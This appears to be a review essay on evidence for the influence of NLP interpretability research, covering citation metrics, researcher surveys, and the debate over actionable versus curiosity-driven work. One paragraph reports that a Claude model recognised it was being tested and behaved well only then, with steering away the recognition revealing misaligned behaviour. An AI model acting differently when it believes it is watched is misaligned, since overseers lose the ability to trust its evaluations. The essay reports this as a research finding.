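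On 556 papers that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, the classifier found only 42% of the interpretability papers, though every paper it labelled as interpretability was correct. Mosbach and colleagues argue that this makes their positive results conservative. But it inflates one of their main results, that most citations to the track's papers come from outside it, because citations from a missed interpretability paper are counted as coming from outside.

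### Growth and citations from other tracks

The number of I&A papers at ACL and EMNLP rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023. This 78% increase was the largest of any track that existed in both years. The 2023 figure includes EMNLP's combined track on "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models", which Mosbach and colleagues counted as interpretability. The combined track does not explain the growth, because ACL kept its language-model track separate and its I&A track still grew from 29 main conference papers to 53.

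To check where the citations came from, they repeated the count using only ACL and EMNLP papers, whose tracks they knew. These papers cited I&A papers 2,283 times. Of those citations, 846 (37%) came from papers in the I&A track and 63% came from papers in other tracks, so the main result does not depend on the classifier.

However, most of the papers that declared interpretability at ACL 2023 were in other tracks, so a citation from another track can still come from interpretability research. Some of the 63% presumably came from such papers, but the study can't show how many.

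The I&A track also cited itself about as often as the average track, so attracting outside citations does not set it apart. Other tracks cited it unevenly. I&A papers made up 11.2% of the references in the Large Language Models track, but only 1.3% in Sentiment Analysis.

### Two measures of importance

Average citation counts can mislead because a few famous papers receive a large share of all citations. Mosbach and colleagues therefore used the citation success index, the probability that a randomly chosen paper from one group has more citations than a randomly chosen paper from another. They compared papers from the same year.

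Suppose three interpretability papers have 1, 4 and 10 citations, and three translation papers have 0, 3 and 30. The translation papers have the higher average, 11 against 5. But if we compare each interpretability paper with each translation paper, the interpretability paper has more citations in five of the nine pairs, so the index is 5/9, or 56%.

In 2023, an interpretability and analysis (I&A) paper had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a machine translation paper. That is a modest advantage, since 50% would mean no difference. Only the tracks on ethics and large language models did better than I&A that year. The 2023 papers were still new when the study appeared, so these comparisons reflect early attention more than lasting influence.

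The second measure, betweenness centrality, shows how often a paper connects other papers. For a paper v, it is based on the sum

Σ σ_st(v) / σ_st

over all pairs of other papers s and t. Here σ_st is the number of shortest citation paths between s and t, and σ_st(v) is the number of those that pass through v. If a paper on bias cites a probing study, which cites a paper on translation, and there is no equally short path, the probing study gets a full point for that pair. If there is one other path of the same length, it gets half a point.

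I&A papers had the second-highest median centrality of any track, 1.23 × 10⁻⁷ after scaling, behind Large Language Models at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷. The values are tiny because a typical paper lies on very few of the paths in such a large network. Centrality was only weakly correlated with citation counts (0.33), so it adds some information. Mosbach and colleagues take the track's high centrality as evidence that it is essential for connecting NLP research. Alternatively, the track may rank high because analysis papers often test a model on several tasks and therefore cite papers from several subfields. Those citations can raise a paper's centrality even if no ideas pass between the subfields.

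### New methods and famous papers

To find out what the citations were for, two of the researchers read the titles and abstracts of several hundred papers and labelled their themes. These included 456 papers from outside interpretability that were strongly influenced by one of the ten most cited I&A papers, according to Semantic Scholar's automatic labels. More than a third of the 456 proposed new methods. For example, some new methods for prompting models with examples drew on an analysis of why such examples help.

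This is good evidence against the claim that interpretability never leads to new methods. But Mosbach and colleagues define interpretability and analysis broadly, as any work that seeks a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave or work internally. Their other example is new methods for reducing bias that cite datasets measuring stereotypes. These datasets test behaviour, so the result does not show that studies of attention heads or circuits have had the same influence.

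Mosbach and colleagues found less influence on the most cited papers. Of the 50 most cited outside the track, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability work. Many of the 50 introduced popular models, datasets or training methods, such as the language model BART. These papers often cited interpretability work, but Mosbach and colleagues conclude that interpretability findings probably did not drive them.

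The other 22 were strongly influenced by at least one interpretability paper. It is hard to judge whether 22 is low without the same count for another track, such as translation or syntax. Researchers cited the most cited I&A papers mainly as background, but cited the most famous papers outside the track mainly for their methods.

### What 138 researchers said

The survey ran from March to June 2024 and received 138 responses, 61% of them from people who did not work on interpretability. Of these respondents, 133 considered interpretability research important. Most agreed that NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without its findings, but not that progress would have been impossible.

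Respondents who worked on interpretability, read a lot of it or often used its concepts rated its effect on progress lower than other respondents did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these people may judge the research more accurately because they know it better. They may also be thinking of different papers, since specialists read many ordinary ones while outsiders mostly see the famous ones.

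Many respondents said that interpretability research influenced their own work:

| Reported influence | Work on interpretability | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Gives them research ideas | 91% | 60% |
| Changes their view of what models can and can't do | 77% | 65% |
| Helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

Only nine people reported no influence. Seventy-two percent called interpretability very important for research on bias and other effects on society, and 63% did so for reasoning and factual knowledge, but 31% called it unimportant for engineering large language models. This fits the citation results, since the most cited papers outside the track include many of the field's models and training methods.

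The sample is probably biased towards interpretability. Mosbach and colleagues advertised the survey on public mailing lists, but also on social media and in their own networks. The respondents they thank by name include Aaron Mueller, Gabriele Sarti, Jaap Jumelet, Nils Feldhus and Yuval Pinter, all of whom have organised BlackboxNLP. Doctoral students made up 41% of the sample, and there were only five full professors and one practitioner outside research. One respondent objected to being asked whether interpretability helps, rather than whether it helps more than other uses of the same time and money.

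### Work the study left out

The study measures the influence of the I&A track and provides almost no evidence about BlackboxNLP. Mosbach and colleagues used the workshop's papers to help train their classifier, but did not include them in the initial set whose influence they measured. They also left out machine learning conference papers and blog posts, where the mechanistic community published much of its work. Such work is in the network only if a citation links it to an ACL or EMNLP paper. The survey partly fills this gap, because respondents could name papers from anywhere. Of the 29 papers that more than one person named as an influence, about a quarter involved probing and 17% were mechanistic.

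The missing conferences have become more important since. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) followed 4,181 established NLP researchers. On average, they published about 4% of their papers at general machine learning venues in 2015 and 31% in 2025. The share they published at ACL-family venues was between 76% and 80% in the years up to 2020 and 63% in 2025.

Jurgens also compared citation counts for papers with similar content. Papers at machine learning venues had 75% more citations than their closest matches at ACL venues, and 118% more when both papers had the same author. Jurgens does not claim that the venue causes the difference, since authors may send their best work to machine learning conferences. The figures cover all NLP topics, so interpretability may differ. If interpretability follows the same pattern, a study based on ACL and EMNLP misses a growing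 number of highly cited papers.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study by Mosbach and colleagues with papers from 2024 or later. The closest comparison is *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024), which examines who uses which methods. Calderon and Reichart used a language model to select and label about 2,000 papers that apply interpretability to text, and a human check confirmed over 90% of its labels.

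Calderon and Reichart found that explanations of how a model's internal components work were about five times as common in NLP as in other fields. Researchers in medicine or social science mostly wanted to know which inputs led to an output, and they favoured methods with easy-to-use software. Neuroscience was an exception. Probing appeared in 64% of its papers, because neuroscientists use it to compare models with brain activity. These results qualify the earlier findings, since work on model internals may influence other NLP researchers but have few users elsewhere.

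### The debate about practical use

The survey also asked what was missing from interpretability research. A quarter of the 42 people who answered wanted a more unified understanding instead of many separate findings. The next most common complaints were that the work was not useful in practice, did not improve models and did not tell anyone what to do. Mosbach and colleagues responded with four recommendations for the field:

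1. Think about the big picture, by connecting existing findings and looking for results that hold for more than one model.
2. Make the work more actionable, for instance by using a finding to make a model fairer or more efficient.
3. Put people at the centre, with realistic tasks, user studies and help from other disciplines.
4. Agree on standard, robust methods, and prefer causal evidence to correlations.

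Mosbach went further in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026), written with Saphra, Wiegreffe and others, including Mor Geva, another author of the 2024 study. The paper argues that the field should judge its work partly by whether it leads to decisions outside interpretability. It asks researchers to name a specific action, test it, and compare the result with ordinary methods such as prompting or further training. One success it cites is induction heads, the attention heads that complete repeated sequences, which influenced the design of Mamba, a newer type of language model.

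The 2024 study by Mosbach and colleagues found that influential I&A papers were most often cited as background, but it also found many new methods among the papers they strongly influenced. It did not count how many citations led to a change in training or architecture. Orgad and colleagues go somewhat beyond these data when they cite the study as showing that the influence of interpretability is mainly conceptual, and that most citations do not credit it with changes to training, architecture or evaluation.

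Reviewers at the 2025 ICML workshop on actionable interpretability had similar concerns. According to Orgad and colleagues, at least one reviewer called the work insufficiently actionable for 21.8% of submissions. That is a notable share for a workshop on this subject, though its reviewers were presumably more alert to the problem than most.

Sarti (2026), one of BlackboxNLP's current organisers, makes the same criticism in *From Insights to Impact*, a dissertation on machine translation. Sarti writes that findings about model internals "rarely translate into practical benefits for end users".

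A survey of people who use explanation methods had more mixed results. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that explanations rarely influence real workflows, yet 76% of their 34 respondents found them moderately or significantly helpful. The sample is small, and people who had good experiences may have been more likely to answer. Some of the benefit may also be imagined, since 44% did not know how to check whether an explanation was any good.

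Moshkovitz and colleagues also used a language model to analyse 617 papers on explainability from three machine learning conferences. They found that 77% proposed a new method and only 11% included a user study. They also checked ACL papers and found broadly similar trends. They aim their criticism at methods that promise to help users, and exempt research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding.

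The mechanistic community has had the same debate. In late 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team recommends checking progress with "proxy tasks", measurable problems where success would be evidence of progress towards a larger goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly measuring how accurately they reconstructed a model's internal states. It later concluded that it had learned far more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

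The team's example of success comes from Anthropic. The rate of misaligned behaviour in tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's internal states, the rate rose to about 8%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stresses that this simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

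Others reject the idea that research needs a practical purpose. Several respondents to the 2024 survey valued understanding for its own sake, and one wrote, "Without it, we're not doing science." *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) replies to Nanda with the example of Galileo. The telescope was useful for spotting ships, and Galileo had no practical reason to point it at the sky, but doing so changed how people understood the universe. Bau believes language models offer a similar opportunity because they are the first intelligence other than our own that researchers can take apart.

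A reader objected that Galileo had hoped to settle a major dispute about whether the Earth moves, and was not just idly curious. Bau agreed and revised the text. The example therefore supports research on important questions more than research on whatever seems interesting. It also leaves out the many curious people who found nothing, so it can't show how much of a field's effort should go into such work.

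The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Orgad and colleagues accept exploratory research, and Bau's own lab also works on practical problems such as detecting deception. The best argument for practical tests applies even to people who only want to understand models. Someone can easily find a convincing explanation of a network with random weights, but would have trouble using that explanation to predict or fix anything.

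An explanation can be correct even if it fails a practical test. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. A researcher could describe a circuit correctly and still find that prompting the model works better than editing the circuit.
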